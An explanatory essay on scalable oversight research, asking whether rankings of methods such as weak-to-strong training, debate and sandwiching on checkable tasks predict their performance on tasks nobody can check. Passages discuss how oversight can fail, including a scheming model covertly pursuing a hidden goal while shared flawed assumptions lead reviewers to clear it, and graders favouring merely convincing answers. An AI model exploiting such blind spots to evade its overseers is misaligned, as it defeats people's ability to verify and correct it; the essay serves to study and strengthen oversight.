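# Whether rankings of oversight methods on checkable tasks predict how they perform on tasks no one can check

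## How oversight methods are compared, and what it means for a ranking to carry over

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot judge well unaided. It develops oversight methods, which are procedures a weaker supervisor uses to train or judge a stronger AI system. The supervisor can be a person, a group of people, or a small AI model that stands in for them. Some methods train the strong system on whatever labels the weak supervisor can produce. Others help the supervisor. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, with the supervisor as judge.

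Researchers compare these methods on checkable tasks, where experts, software tests, a proof, or simply waiting (as with a weather forecast) can reliably show which answers are right. They have little choice, because they can't calculate a success rate without this information. But people want the methods for uncheckable tasks, where no available person or procedure can determine which answers are right.

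Suppose a developer is about to hand part of its safety research to AI agents, but nobody on its staff can reliably tell a sound research conclusion from a plausible wrong one. The developer does have scores for several oversight methods on exam questions, chess puzzles and coding problems. If it chooses the method that scored highest, it is betting that the methods would rank in roughly the same order on the research. The exam questions, puzzles and coding problems are proxy tasks, the research is the target task, and ranking transfer means that the order is roughly the same on both.

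It is hard to avoid assuming that rankings on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones, and the evidence for this can be lopsided. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, compares debate with recursive reward modelling, in which trained models take over part of a person's judging, and process reward models, which score each intermediate step of a piece of reasoning. Results in mathematics favour process reward models, because a single step there often has a verifiable answer. Open-ended agent work often lacks such answers, and the survey concludes that it is premature to rank the three methods for agents in real use.

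Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in training in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. In their example, the target task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model behaves honestly, and the trainable proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Skill at the proxy might well transfer to the target, but they point out that nobody can measure whether it does without a way to evaluate the target. Choosing an oversight method by its proxy score has the same problem.

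### Gold labels and sandwiching

A gold label is an answer that researchers trust enough to score a method against, though it can be flawed. For example, ImageNet, an influential test of image recognition, gives each picture a single label, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels.

A test of oversight needs gold labels that the supervisor can't see, because a supervisor who could look up the answers would only be doing ordinary supervision. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets both conditions by choosing a task on which an AI model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts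 use an oversight method to get good work out of the model, without help from the experts or access to anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. Bowman and colleagues call this the inner loop. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment.

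Their own trial simplified the design. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question so that nobody could read the whole story. Each task had five participants and 100 questions. The researchers dropped one participant from each group for scoring too high, because the design requires participants who are less capable than the model. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others, and also beat the model. With the model's help, the remaining participants outscored the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided work by up to 36.

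*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. The non-expert is a user who wants software but cannot fully specify it or check the result. An expert who took no part in the process scores how closely the output matches what the user meant.

Bowman and colleagues say they ultimately want techniques that let people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, so that the experts become unnecessary. When that happens, everything known about a technique will have come from tasks that experts could do.

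### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, replaced the weak human with a weak model, which lets researchers compare oversight methods on any task that has gold labels. The procedure has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor. Measure its accuracy, then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes and all.
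2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those flawed labels and measure its accuracy.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on gold labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The student might simply learn to copy the supervisor, errors included. The hope is that it already knows a good deal about the task from its earlier training, so that the weak labels only need to point it towards knowledge it has. To express how far this succeeds, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

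PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 20 points, and the student closes 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

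None of the terms in this fraction can be computed on an uncheckable task. The accuracies of the weak supervisor and the student are measured against gold labels, and the ceiling needs gold labels both to train the model and to score it. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that these labels will be missing for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, and that they use the labels for scientific purposes. They are stricter about what counts as a method. Stopping the student's training when its true accuracy peaks raises the PGR, but they exclude it because a developer without gold labels could not tell when the peak occurred.

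Within one task, with supervisor and ceiling held fixed, PGR and plain accuracy always rank methods in the same order, but their averages over several tasks can disagree. For example, one task might have a weak score of 60 and a ceiling of 80, and another a weak score of 88 and a ceiling of 90. If method X scores 64 and 90 and method Y scores 70 and 88, Y has the higher average accuracy, 79 against 77. X has the higher average PGR, 0.6 against 0.25, because its two-point gain on the second task closes the whole gap between the weak score and the ceiling. So a ranking on checkable tasks depends partly on how scores are combined across tasks, even before we ask whether it transfers. Burns and colleagues reported medians over 22 language tasks, and found no method that worked consistently in all their settings.

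### Beyond human ability and beyond checking

Descriptions of the target tasks often conflate being too hard for people to do with being impossible for people to check, but a task can have either property without the other.

| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| **Within human ability** | An exam question with an answer key | Deciding what a research paper's results imply |
| **Beyond unaided human ability** | A proof no mathematician had found, in a form a proof checker accepts | Judging whether a million lines of intricate code from a superhuman system are safe to run |

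Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of work that is very hard but still checkable. A proof checker is a program that tests every inference in a formal proof against fixed rules. It can determine whether a proof is valid even when most people could neither find the proof nor follow it. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually a far smaller job. By contrast, scientists draw conclusions from papers every day, and no answer key exists for whether those conclusions are right.

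Sandwiching experiments are mostly in the upper left of the table, and the cases that worry safety researchers are in the lower right. Getting from one to the other means moving down to harder tasks and right to tasks no one can check. Researchers can test the downward move because tasks in the lower left cell can still be scored. They cannot test the move to the right in the same way. A method that performs well on superhuman mathematics has shown that it can cope with a very capable system, but only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

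Whether a task counts as checkable depends on what procedures are available, and it can change. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) considered questions that span several fields, where no single expert can name the right answer but each may be able to rule an option out. These partial labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy without anyone supplying a correct answer. If a question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, a wrong answer from the model will match the excluded option a third of the time. So if the model's answers match the excluded option on 10% of questions, the model must be wrong on about 30%.

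Tasks also differ in how clear their criteria for success are. Leike wrote about crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues adopted the terms for the two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as writing the code for a specified experiment, has clear criteria, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people cannot say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one, and their votes make good gold labels. On what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more judges does not fix this, because averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction.

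Fuzzy and uncheckable tasks thus overlap only partly. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring what AI systems can do, counts a task as fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. Deciding whether a program hides a back door is fuzzy in the second sense, because there is a definite answer but we may be unable to find it. The essay also describes a selection effect that bears on every comparison of oversight methods. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so they seldom make it into benchmarks, and the available proxy tasks are a skewed sample of the work people care about. The essay suggests human grading, such as asking the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept a change that an AI system wrote. This makes more tasks usable as proxies, but only where the maintainers' judgement is good.

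### Scores, gains and order

"The results carry over" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the score does: a method that gets 72% on the proxy gets about 72% on the target. It can mean that the gain does, so that a method 12 points better than some baseline on the proxy is about 12 points better on the target, whatever the absolute level. Or it can mean only that the order does, with the best method on the proxy still the best on the target, the runner-up still second, and so on. If scores carry over exactly, gains do too, and if gains do, so does the order. None of this holds in reverse, so order is the least demanding of the three, and for a developer who merely has to pick a method it is nearly all that matters. (A developer deciding whether any method is good enough to rely on needs the score.)

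A ranking can largely carry over even when scores and the size of gains do not, as an experiment on image recognition shows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller benchmark CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points. Gaps between models widened, with each point of advantage on the old test becoming about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. The original ImageNet leader fell to third place and the fourth-place model took first, but both scored 72.2% on the new test, so choosing a model by the old ranking would have sacrificed almost no accuracy. The experiment ranked models rather than oversight methods, and both the old and new tests had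 answer keys.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use this and similar evidence to argue that benchmarks support conclusions about rankings better than conclusions about scores. In their account, performance on a particular set of test items has to represent performance on items of that kind, that performance has to extend to other benchmarks, and performance across benchmarks has to represent the task in the abstract. Whether performance extends to other benchmarks is mainly an empirical question, and researchers could test it for image recognition. The step to the abstract task depends mostly on argument about whether the benchmark captures what is essential. When no one can check the target task, there is no further benchmark to test on, so the conclusion depends more on that argument than it did for ImageNet.

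The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation. For n methods without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's rank on one task and its rank on the other. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Now take five methods whose order is the same on both tasks except that the top two have changed places. Two of the differences are 1 in size and the rest are 0, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. That looks like excellent agreement, and the developer has picked the wrong method. Had the bottom two changed places instead, ρ would again be 0.9 and the choice would be right. With twenty methods, a swap at the top leaves ρ at 0.998.

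A better measure for this purpose is the loss from choosing the proxy's winner. Write T(m) for the score of method m on the target. Then

loss = T(best method on the target) − T(best method on the proxy)

If a ranking puts the top two methods in the wrong order and they would score 71 and 70 on the target, choosing the worse one loses one point. If they would score 90 and 60, the same mistake loses thirty points, but the rank correlation is the same in both cases. Conversely, five methods within a point of each other may come out in reverse order, with ρ at −1, and the wrong choice loses at most one point. The loss can't be calculated on an uncheckable target either, but researchers can calculate it between two checkable tasks by treating one as if its answers were unknown until they have chosen a method.

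Rankings are noisy, so correlations between them also need a baseline. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, programs that turn texts into lists of numbers, by how well they sorted library material by subject. Changing only the random seed gave median rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 on a single collection, so a correlation of 0.96 between two collections is about as high as can be expected. Comparisons of oversight methods usually have fewer than 24 entries, which makes high correlations more likely by chance. With five methods, a random shuffle produces a correlation of 0.9 or more in 5 cases out of 120, and with three methods it reproduces the order exactly one time in six.

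Two tests that appear to measure the same thing do not always rank models similarly. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared models' ranking on a task's own test set with their ranking on items retrieved as relevant to that task. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models keep their order. Agreement was often low, and sometimes near zero or negative. Small samples drawn from the original test set reproduced its ranking fairly well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *BenchBrowser* attributes the disagreement to differences in how test makers turn one skill into questions, and to mismatched marking rubrics.

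### Why an order can change

A simple model from statistics separates the changes that matter to a ranking from those that do not. Write the score of method m on task t as

S(m, t) = μ + a(m) + b(t) + c(m, t)

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how much better or worse than average the method is in general, and b(t) is how easy the task is. The last term, c(m, t), is the interaction: what is left over because this method suits this task unusually well or badly. Subtract the score of method B from that of method A on the same task, and μ and b(t) cancel:

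S(A, t) − S(B, t) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, t) − c(B, t)]

If the target is harder than the proxy by the same amount for every method, scores fall but the gains and the order stay the same. Only an interaction between method and task can change a gain, and it puts B ahead of A only if it shifts the gap in B's favor by more than A's lead on the proxy. A lead of twenty points is therefore safer to extrapolate than a lead of two, though how much safer depends on how large interactions are between tasks of the relevant kind. The interaction that stretched the gains on the new ImageNet test did not change the order, because multiplying every difference by 1.1 reverses none of them.

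An invented example shows how a damaging reversal can arise. Method A only elicits correct answers that the strong model can already give, so it scores k, the share of questions the model can answer correctly. Method B uses a procedure that scores 0.5 on every task. On a proxy task where k is 0.8, A wins by 0.3. On a target task where k is 0.3, B wins by 0.2, so a developer who chose A because of the proxy result scores 0.2 lower than they would have with B. The order flips whenever k falls below 0.5, even though both methods still work as designed and the measurements are correct. Adding more proxy tasks would not help if the model could answer most of the questions on all of them, because A would win each time and the ranking would look very stable.

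In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They had AI agents invent weak-to-strong training methods on a dataset of human preferences between chat replies, then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's answers before any training on the task, which were much weaker for code. They could detect the failure because they had labels for the code. In the invented example, k is itself an accuracy, so a developer cannot tell whether k is above or below 0.5 when the target task is uncheckable.

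## The case that rankings carry over

The method that failed on code relied on something the new task did not supply. People who expect rankings to carry over can accept that this sometimes happens. They think interactions between method and task are usually small compared with the real differences between methods, and that the lack of an answer key doesn't make them larger. Some of their reasons concern how oversight methods work, and others come from the record of rankings elsewhere in machine learning.

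### Drawing out what the model already knows

Weak-to-strong training relies on elicitation, or drawing out what the strong model already knows. Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model should have the relevant knowledge, since a model that can write complicated code should also know whether that code does what the user asked for. The strong model's knowledge does not depend on whether a person has the correct answers.

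Several of their results fit this account. On many of the seven language tasks they tried, their largest models, given five labelled examples in the prompt and no further training, rivalled models fine-tuned on gold labels. Five examples are very few to teach a task from nothing. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out correct answers. The probes averaged 72% on the original models and 78% on models first trained on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find in the activations. Full fine-tuning on gold labels gave 82%.

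To get from here to a claim about rankings, suppose that methods differ only in how thoroughly they elicit. Method m closes the same share e(m) of the gap on every task, where W(t) is the weak supervisor's accuracy on task t and C(t) is the ceiling:

S(m, t) = W(t) + e(m) × [C(t) − W(t)]

The lead of method A over method B is then

S(A, t) − S(B, t) = [e(A) − e(B)] × [C(t) − W(t)]

If A closes 80% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling and B closes 50%, A leads by 6 points on a task with a 20-point gap and by 1.5 points on a task with a 5-point gap. A stays ahead on every task where the ceiling is above the weak supervisor, whether or not anyone can measure the gap.

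The share of the gap that a real method closes varies by task. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, plain training on weak labels typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chat reply people would prefer. The ranking still carries over if a task that reduces one method's share reduces every method's share to a similar degree. This is most plausible when all the methods compared work by elicitation. The argument would not apply to the invented method B, which scored 0.5 regardless of what the model knew.

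The argument also assumes that the student already has the knowledge to be drawn out. Simple science questions like those in the tests probably appear in the student's training text. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make elicitation look easier than it will be for knowledge that no human has written down. In one of their tests without this problem, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, supervised newer vision models that had learned from pictures without category labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet. So a model can have the right categories without having seen the answers, although people recognise these categories easily.

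### Burning the answer key

A second reason to expect rankings to carry over doesn't depend on any assumption about what models know. Suppose we train a student on weak labels for a set of questions that has an answer key. If we then delete the key and repeat the run with the same random seed, we get an identical student, because training never uses the key. Its accuracy is also the same, although nobody can calculate it any more. This is true of every method that runs without gold labels, so the ranking of these methods is also the same.

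This proves that checkability itself has no causal effect on a blind method (one that never sees gold labels). If a ranking fails to carry over, something else about the target task must be responsible.

Uncheckable tasks may well differ from checkable ones in more than lacking an answer key, because the reason they lack one can also affect how the methods perform. If no expert can settle a question, the weak supervisor's labels are probably worse, and its mistakes may all be biased in the same direction. The strong model has probably also read fewer correct answers to questions of that kind. Either difference could help one method more than another.

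Keeping an experiment blind is also harder than it seems. In Burns and colleagues' procedure, the student never sees gold labels, but the weak supervisor was trained on them. That is impossible on an uncheckable task, so the supervisor has to be a person or a model trained on something else. The researchers also scored their methods against gold labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Using gold labels just to stop training when true accuracy peaked raised the PGR on language tasks by 10 percentage points over stopping by the weak labels, which is enough to reorder methods that are close together. Wen and colleagues removed the labels from their AI agents' workspace but sent back a score after every submission. A method can therefore run without gold labels even though they were used to design it. Deleting the labels afterwards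 would not change its results on the old questions, but its settings may no longer be good for new ones.

### Wind tunnels

One way to handle a target that may differ from the proxies in unknown ways is to test on many proxies that differ from each other. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from aerospace, where engineers put aircraft parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers to predict how they will perform in the air. A part that fails these tests is unlikely to be safe in flight, even though neither test is a real flight.

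Clymer and colleagues study reward models, which learn to judge which of two responses is better. A developer might train one on requests that are easy to judge, such as a grocery list for a healthy meal, and hope that it also judges well when the request is for sweeping advances in AI safety research. Nobody can score it on the second kind of request, so they built 69 smaller shifts between training examples and test examples, each with answers they could score. A method may learn only from the training examples, as it would have to in real use. They argue that a method that handles many loosely similar shifts is more likely to handle the shift to requests nobody can score.

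Variety matters because a method can succeed on one jump by luck or by exploiting a quirk of the data, but it is less likely to succeed that way on every jump. Clymer and colleagues found that good results between very different subjects could be misleading, so they also included jumps designed to expose particular failures.

Suppose method A has beaten method B on 15 jumps out of 15, and we had no prior view about how often it would. If the target were a sixteenth jump drawn at random from the same population, the chance of A winning again would be 16/17, or about 94%, by Laplace's rule of succession. But the target is not a random draw, because researchers can only build jumps whose far side they can score. A more varied set of proxies makes it more reasonable to treat the target as another member of the set, but every proxy still has gold labels, which the target lacks.

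Aircraft engineers know from fluid dynamics which quantities a small model in a wind tunnel must share with a full-sized aircraft, and they can compare tunnel results with measurements from real flights. There is no comparable theory of what a proxy task must share with an uncheckable one. *Testbed evals*, a forum essay, suggests that regulators could require a developer to show control over toy jumps before deploying a model. Without a theory of similarity, a failed test would still be informative, but relying on a pass would take a good deal of trust.

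### The record of model rankings

Machine learning has a long record of rankings that held when the test changed. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, and models scored much lower on it, but their order barely changed. AlexNet, for example, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% but ranked 64th on both test sets. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. This suggests that the new images were harder for all the models, and a change like that largely cancels out when models are compared.

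That test set imitated the original, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size of 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. None of the categories appear in ImageNet. The pictures come from the web, selected by their captions, and no person checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known image classifier designs from scratch, with a tuning budget fixed in advance so that they could not tune a model to reach its expected rank. Accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, yet the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative gains were also similar. With each model's accuracy expressed as a multiple of AlexNet's, the scores on the two datasets fell close to a straight line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

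ImageNot concludes that clean labels may not be necessary for ranking models. If that extended to oversight methods, developers could rank them on tasks where only fallible labels are available. However, there is no evident reason why the label errors in the ImageNot dataset would favor one model design over another. When people grade work they cannot properly check, their errors favor whichever method produces the most convincing answers.

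Rankings of language models have carried over less consistently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on the order of roughly three pairs of models in four. Agreement was little higher between benchmarks of the same skill, at 0.55 for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had been trained more for some tests, so they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about seven pairs of models in eight, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

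This partly supports the optimistic view, because much of the disagreement had a cause that researchers could remove. But the remedy used gold labels for every benchmark, and a developer facing an uncheckable task has no gold labels and must use models as released. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its method prepares each model by reinforcement learning without labelled training data, and it also brought conflicting rankings on two sets of mathematics questions much closer together.

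A few studies come closer to testing this question by comparing scores on checkable benchmarks with people's judgements of open-ended answers. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, compared scores on 160 benchmarks with ratings from more than 2,000 people on over 13,000 conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. The exceptions included safety and resistance to prompts designed to elicit dishonest or harmful answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. The study had only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size, so the correlations are much weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of ratings. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.85 between exam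 scores and human ratings, the highest among its tests. In both studies, the ratings record which answers people preferred, and those answers may not have been correct.

All of these studies rank models rather than methods of supervising them. This matters because models vary enormously in general ability. The models Zhang and colleagues tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after equal preparation a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores. A larger, better-trained model tends to do better on every task. Researchers usually compare oversight methods on the same strong model, so this advantage cancels out. The remaining differences between methods may be small enough to reverse depending on how well each method suits the task, and we can't tell from model rankings whether they are.

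### From graded problems to ungraded ones

Wen and colleagues write that solving weak-to-strong supervision "in a general way" would let developers train models on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which announced the work, describes the problem as a mirror of supervising models smarter than people. Wen and colleagues' conclusion depends largely on the solution being general. A high PGR on several datasets is evidence of a general solution only if success on those datasets extends to the problems that nobody can grade.

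Better model performance on uncheckable tasks would not by itself show that rankings of oversight methods carry over to them. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic said that training on tasks with verifiable results already makes models better at tasks without them. Amodei's examples of the latter were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel, and Amodei was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to such abilities. If training does carry over in this way, strong models will know more about uncheckable tasks, which helps the elicitation argument. But the best method for drawing out that knowledge need not be the one that did best on exam questions, and the order of methods could reverse even if a model became an excellent novelist.

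If rankings carry over, methods compared on exam questions, chess puzzles, code and human preferences should come out in much the same order each time, apart from near-ties that a new random seed could also reverse. The order should also hold as the questions get harder and as the gap in ability between student and supervisor widens. A developer who chooses a method using one of these tasks, before seeing the labels for another, should find it nearly as accurate on the second task as the best method there. Researchers can test these predictions now. Stable rankings would not prove that the order holds on tasks no one can check, but if the order often changes between checkable tasks, there is little reason to expect it to survive that larger step.

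## The case that checkable tasks mislead

Even if oversight methods ranked the same on every checkable task, they could rank differently on tasks no one can check, because checkable tasks are a skewed sample of the work people want to supervise. The features that make a task checkable may also favor some methods over others.

Ordinary benchmarks show how this kind of selection works. AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that results on such an exam would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. With a team of expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and fewer than 10% used complete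 real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gathered 56 benchmarks, leaving out any that needed human grading or more than one exchange with the model. They did this to keep the study affordable, and people who test oversight methods face the same pressures. The tasks that remain are short and can be scored by a computer. This selection makes a ranking misleading only if the missing features affect some methods more than others, which seems likely for at least four features.

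### What the answer key filters out

Some questions have no answer key because they depend on values. Two people can agree on every fact about a new drug and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Elicitation methods only work if there is an answer to draw out, and a question like this may not have one.

The confidence loss did best on Burns and colleagues' language tasks. Ordinary training pushes the student towards the weak labels, and the confidence loss also pushes it towards its own predictions, even where they differ from those labels. This usually moves the student towards the truth on science questions, but on questions of values it increases the student's confidence in its initial answer. Unsupervised elicitation, which uses no outside labels and may look for mutually consistent answers, has a similar weakness because opposed moral views can each be consistent. Methods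 that present the considerations to a range of human judges should do relatively better on questions of values, but a test with one gold label per question does not measure this advantage.

Burns and colleagues did include ethics datasets. One tests whether a model can tell if an excuse is valid in a given situation. Scoring requires a settled answer, though, so the hardest cases are probably missing. They also explicitly assume that nobody has to solve hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they are right, the missing cases matter much less for their plan to align such a researcher.

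Tasks can also lack an answer key because their outcomes come years later, or never. Test items are short by comparison. In Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles, for example, the models had to predict only the first in a sequence of best moves.

The ranking of two oversight methods can reverse just because tasks get longer. Suppose method A checks work step by step, each check is right 99% of the time independently of the others, and A's overall verdict is right only if every check is. Method B looks only at the finished work and judges it correctly 60% of the time, whatever its length. With 10 steps, A is right about 90% of the time, far more often than B. With 100 steps, A is right only about 37% of the time, less often than B. In real work some errors cancel out or are discovered later, so B might overtake A only on much longer tasks, but we can't find that length by testing on ten-step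 tasks. Long horizons are an even bigger problem for methods that learn from outcomes, because they get no feedback until the outcome arrives.

The kind of mistakes a judge makes also matters. If a judge is right 60% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 verdicts is right about 98% of the time, but if the judge has a blind spot, all 101 verdicts share it. Tests in which judges err mostly at random therefore make methods that pool many verdicts look better than they are.

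Burns and colleagues measured how much the pattern of errors matters in weak-to-strong training. For each dataset they made several sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different errors. In one set they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest examples, or of the examples on which a model trained on gold labels was most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely across these sets. When the errors were random, students often learned the signal in the labels without learning the mistakes.

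*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a forum essay, states the problem for debate more formally. It treats the human judge as a function H that answers questions with some randomness. The rules of the debate are a procedure M that can consult H, and the developer wants M(H) to be safe. M can overcome noise in H by consulting it often enough, but coping with systematic error is a separate requirement. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, describes it in a forum comment as a fast way to evaluate a very large computation made up of human judgements. If the humans are systematically biased, the full computation can itself go wrong, so a debate that perfectly reproduces its result doesn't help. Irving thinks some protocols may be robust to some kinds of systematic error, but testing them on exam questions where the judges have no shared blind spot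 won't show which ones are.

The last feature is evidence that a judge has to weigh as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each study is certain to come out well if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of coming out well if it is. If the studies are independent, ten good results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose all ten rely on a shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they all come out well whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 6. A reviewer who checked each study separately could find nothing wrong in how it was done and still be far too confident that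 the model is not scheming.

This should count against debate and other methods that break a question into parts. Bowkis and colleagues note that most existing protocols recombine the parts in a simple way, and that debate treats a claim as a deductive argument. Many exam questions in mathematics and physics have that structure, so they suit debate. Weak-to-strong training asks the supervisor for a single overall label and has no such step, but this helps little if the supervisor overlooks the shared assumption when labelling. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking a question up is still useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in alignment research.

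All four arguments concern the direction of a possible bias, and none measures its size. Researchers can test some of these features better by adding them to tasks with answer keys than by reasoning about them.

### Proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are concerned with training AI agents, not with choosing between oversight methods. They call the agent's target task the true task, and the easier task used for training the training proxy. Relying on the proxy requires three things to be true:

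1. The two tasks are tightly coupled, so that good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. They stay coupled when the agent moves from training to deployment.
3. The agent's performance itself survives that move.

They worry less about the second and third conditions, because a developer can keep training the agent on data from deployment. The first is harder, because people can't measure the coupling directly if they can't evaluate the true task. In their honesty example, the agent learns to predict the results of honesty tests, so its training can be no better than those tests.

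Bowkis and colleagues are not reassured by Dario Amodei's expectation that training on verifiable tasks will carry over to unverifiable ones. They attribute models' progress in writing to people being able to recognise good writing and reward it in training. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same progress on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

A ranking of oversight methods needs similar conditions. One method's lead over another on the proxy has to indicate a lead on the target, and keep doing so as models become more capable and the work changes. These conditions are less demanding than those for training, but the remedies work less well for rankings. New data from deployment can maintain an agent's skills, but it can't correct a ranking unless it comes with gold labels.

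For the first condition, Bowkis and colleagues suggest either learning enough about generalization to predict it or finding better ways to evaluate the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight. Using scalable oversight here is circular for a developer who is trying to find out which oversight method to trust. If the developer uses debate to score the methods, a method that makes the same mistakes as debate will score well. The developer would need either a theory that predicts which methods generalize or a way to check results on the true task that does not depend on the methods being compared.

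### A forecast that the order will change

Burns and colleagues describe two differences between their experiments and supervising a superhuman model. Both could make today's results too optimistic, and one leads them to predict that the ranking of methods will change.

The problem they call pretraining leakage, mentioned earlier, is that the student may have read answers to questions like those in the tests. A superhuman model might instead have gained its most valuable knowledge through reinforcement learning or by finding patterns nobody had written down.

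The leak probably helps some methods more than others. Burns and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, putting examples labelled by a weak supervisor in the prompt without further training. This did worse than plain fine-tuning on weak labels for small students but about as well or better for the largest, where fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

They conjecture that leakage inflates the measured performance of prompting more than that of fine-tuning. A prompt encourages a model to continue the text in a likely way, which works well when similar questions and answers were common in its training text. Fine-tuning encourages the model to output what it knows, however it learned it. If the conjecture is correct, prompting should do worse relative to fine-tuning on tasks whose answers nobody has written down, and where the two methods now perform about equally, plain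 fine-tuning should do better on such tasks.

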